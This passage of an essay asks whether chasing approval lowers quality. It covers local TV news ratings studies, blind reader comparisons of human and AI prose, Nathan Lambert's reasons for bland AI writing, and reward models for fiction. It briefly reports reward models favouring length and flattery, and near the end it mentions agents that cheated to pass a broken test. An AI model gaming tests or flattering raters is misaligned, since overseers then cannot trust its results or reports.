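Ownership is another possible cause. Cooper and Turner argue in *The Negative Effect of Concentration and Vertical Integration on Diversity and Quality* that American television got worse between about 1985 and 2005 because the networks came to favour programmes from their own companies. Independent producers' share of the networks' prime-time programmes fell from nearly half in the late 1980s to less than 20 percent. The two accounts are compatible if broadcast television declined while cable improved. But the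 networks were losing viewers and awards to cable in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of any decline came from ownership.

### Local news and what newsrooms believed

American local news offers a more direct test of whether pursuing an audience lowers quality, because many newsrooms believed that crime, scandal and striking pictures won ratings and that serious reporting lost them. From 1998 to 2002 the Project for Excellence in Journalism, a research group, compared the quality of newscasts with their ratings, and the work led to the book *We Interrupt This Newscast* (2007). A team of news professionals set the quality standards, which included local relevance, balance and authoritative sources and gave very little weight to presentation. Coders then scored thousands of stories against these standards.

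The early results only partly contradicted the newsrooms' theory. Pew Research Center (1999) reported that in the first year, the best of 61 stations were more likely to succeed than to fail, but the lowest-scoring stations did just as well. After three years and 146 stations, Pew Research Center's *Local TV News Project 2000* (2000) reported that 64 percent of A-grade stations had rising ratings, nearly double the figure for most other grades. Only a tenth of the stations had earned an A, so that percentage is based on about 15 stations.

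The advantage then shrank. Pertilla and Belt (2002), in *How Strong is the Case for Quality?*, gave a figure of 47 percent for A-grade stations and acknowledged that D-grade stations had done best that year. TV Technology's *News You Can Lose* reported that 11 of the 12 stations with an A in 2002 had flat or falling ratings. Good journalism looked better on other measures. Stations that kept or added to the audience of the preceding programme averaged 380 points for quality, and those that lost much of it averaged 339. Researchers who try several measures of success are more likely to find a favourable one by chance, but the project had already found a similar pattern at 28 stations in 2000.

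A later analysis by Todd Belt and Marion Just is more convincing because it accounted for time slot, preceding programme, network and market size. It covered nearly 34,000 stories from 154 stations (Pacific Standard's *Local News*) and found that better newscasts had higher ratings. Rosenstiel, Just and colleagues (2007) add in *The Knowledge Base*, a chapter of the book, that longer, more detailed lead stories attracted larger audiences, and that police tape and flashing lights did not attract viewers by themselves.

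*Too Good to Be True?*, Michael Schudson and Danielle Haas's CJR review of the research, raises three objections. The analysis counts viewers but not the cost of good reporting, which may exceed the revenue from the extra viewers. Good reporting may be the result of large audiences, which bring in the money for it, rather than their cause. Stations may also advertise their rare investigations heavily, and the advertising may attract the viewers. On the second objection, Belt and Just reply that they found no correlation between resources and ratings, although they also write that stations cut budgets when ratings fall.

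The study gives good reason to doubt that sensational news reliably gets higher ratings, and weaker reason to think that better journalism would raise them. If the newsrooms' theory was wrong, stations that cut serious reporting to please viewers lowered quality because they misjudged those viewers, and better audience research would have helped. Reward models have similarly overpredicted how much raters like vagueness and jargon.

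### Blind comparisons of human and AI writing

OpenAI's raters preferred the company's early InstructGPT models to much larger models without preference training. This was real progress, but OpenAI had trained the InstructGPT models to win raters' approval, so the raters' preference isn't an independent check on quality. Blind reading tests come closer, especially with expert judges, because the readers didn't supply the training data and don't know which texts came from a model.

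Such tests have given conflicting results. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) notes that ordinary readers often prefer AI-written texts, and cites a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which such readers preferred AI-written texts even to Shakespeare. Expert judges in other studies consistently favoured human writing. The paper attributes part of the conflict to differences in what readers value. One group, mostly non-experts, gives weight to rich vocabulary and easy reading.

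Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had trained writers and general readers judge the same texts. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same task and instructions. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also trained a version of GPT-4o on that author's complete works. The 28 writers, who never judged their own passages, and 516 college-educated general readers then made 10,920 blind choices between a human passage and an AI one.

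The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which need some care. It divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Because readers had to choose one or the other, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The experts' ratio of 0.13 for quality looks like a preference of nearly eight to one for human writing, but it means that they chose the AI passage about 27 percent of the time, which is less than three to one. In the same terms, readers chose the AI passage this often:

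| Readers | Prompted models, quality | Prompted models, style | Author-tuned model, quality | Author-tuned model, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

Experts disliked the ordinary models' prose, while general readers slightly preferred it to trained writers' prose. After the model was trained on a single author's work, both groups preferred its prose to the writers'. Training on more of an author's text didn't improve the results. The typical cost was $81 per author.

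The general readers hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted models' passages. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model trained on choices like those of the general readers would learn a weak average preference drawn from many different tastes.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons that 28 expert and 131 lay judges gave for choosing between human and AI passages. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. Experts wrote about voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The percentages differ somewhat from the first paper's. Experts chose the human passage 82.7 percent of the time against prompted models and the AI passage 62 percent of the time after tuning.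 Both papers describe 28 writers imitating 50 authors, so the second is probably not an independent replication.

These results cover only short passages written in imitation of another author's voice, and nobody had to sustain a book-length plot. All three models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. Within those limits, the experiment shows that a model can write prose that experts prefer to a trained writer's, even when they reject its ordinary prose. It doesn't show that preference training caused the original weakness, because it didn't include a version of GPT-4o from before that training.

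### Lambert's reasons for middling prose

In *Why AI writing is mid*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who helps to train the Olmo models, gives several reasons for the weakness of AI writing. One is that developers find style hard to measure and balance it against many other goals. The author-tuned models fit this explanation, since their writing improved greatly once a single author's style became the goal. But that training also gave them thousands of pages of excellent prose, so the examples may have mattered as much as the change of goal.

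He also argues that developers suppress quirks by optimizing for an average user. The general readers' lack of agreement supports this, as does the fact that pooling votes can rank a mild pun above a daring joke that most people prefer. But pooling can't be the whole cause, since one version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety in supervised training.

He adds that good writing takes longer to read, while most users want information quickly, and that annotators paid a fixed sum per item have a reason to hurry. The lay judges' preference for easy passages is consistent with this. But general readers chose the author-tuned passages more often than the ordinary AI ones when each competed with human writing, so a distinctive voice didn't put them off. They may be less patient when they want practical instructions. None of these studies tests the effect of paying annotators by the item.

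Another of his reasons is that training picks up easier signals, such as length and flattery. Experiments have shown that reward models respond to both, but not how much this harms prose. In the blind comparison by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts were less likely to choose prompted passages that a detector recognised as AI-written. Measurable features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for only about 16 percent of that effect.

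Lambert's last two reasons are harder to test. He thinks models write blandly because developers train them to be neutral, while the best writing expresses a clear opinion. The study of flattened summaries gives this some support, but it measured emotional tone rather than opinion, and its results were inconsistent. He also says there is little money in better prose. His example is GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better than other models but was slow and expensive, so OpenAI soon withdrew it. One example can't show how much commercial pressure matters. Lambert's colleagues do offer some evidence about approval, since many of them think the Olmo models with lower scores on LMArena and AlpacaEval suit their needs better.

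He didn't expect models to come close to the best human writers within a few years. The author-tuned passages suggest he was too pessimistic about 450-word pieces, but they don't show whether he was wrong about novels.

### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often measure quality without relying on anyone's approval. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. In 500 attempts, it has a more than 99 percent chance of solving it at least once, and a program that checks answers can find the correct one. Training can then make such answers more common, and further attempts keep helping as long as the check is sound. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) credits this kind of reward with the rapid progress in both fields. By 2025 models could solve geometry problems from the mathematical Olympiad, and they have advanced much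 further since.

Fein and colleagues tried to build a similar judge for fiction. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum to predict which story in each pair had more upvotes. The best models picked the correct story in 78 percent of new pairs. They then had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 people to compare the story that a reward model ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest. People chose the top-ranked story 56.4 percent of the time.

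The story ranked best of 64 was preferred to the one ranked worst only slightly more often than chance, whereas a reliable check on 64 attempts at a mathematics problem can separate a right answer from a wrong one. This was partly because the judge was unreliable, scoring between 47 and 54 percent on four of five outside tests of writing quality. The stories may also have been too similar for anyone to strongly prefer one, since a finished model varies its fiction so little.

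Mathematics and code have benefited from more investment by developers, as well as from having answers that programs can check. Lambert says that no company is willing to give up ability in either for slightly better prose. The agents that cheated to pass a broken test showed that programs that check answers have faults too.

Fiction can also improve without a check or a vote. The author-tuned models learned by imitating books that critics and prize juries had chosen over many years. Models have much less proven advice to imitate, because few people record what advice they received, whether they followed it and how things turned out.
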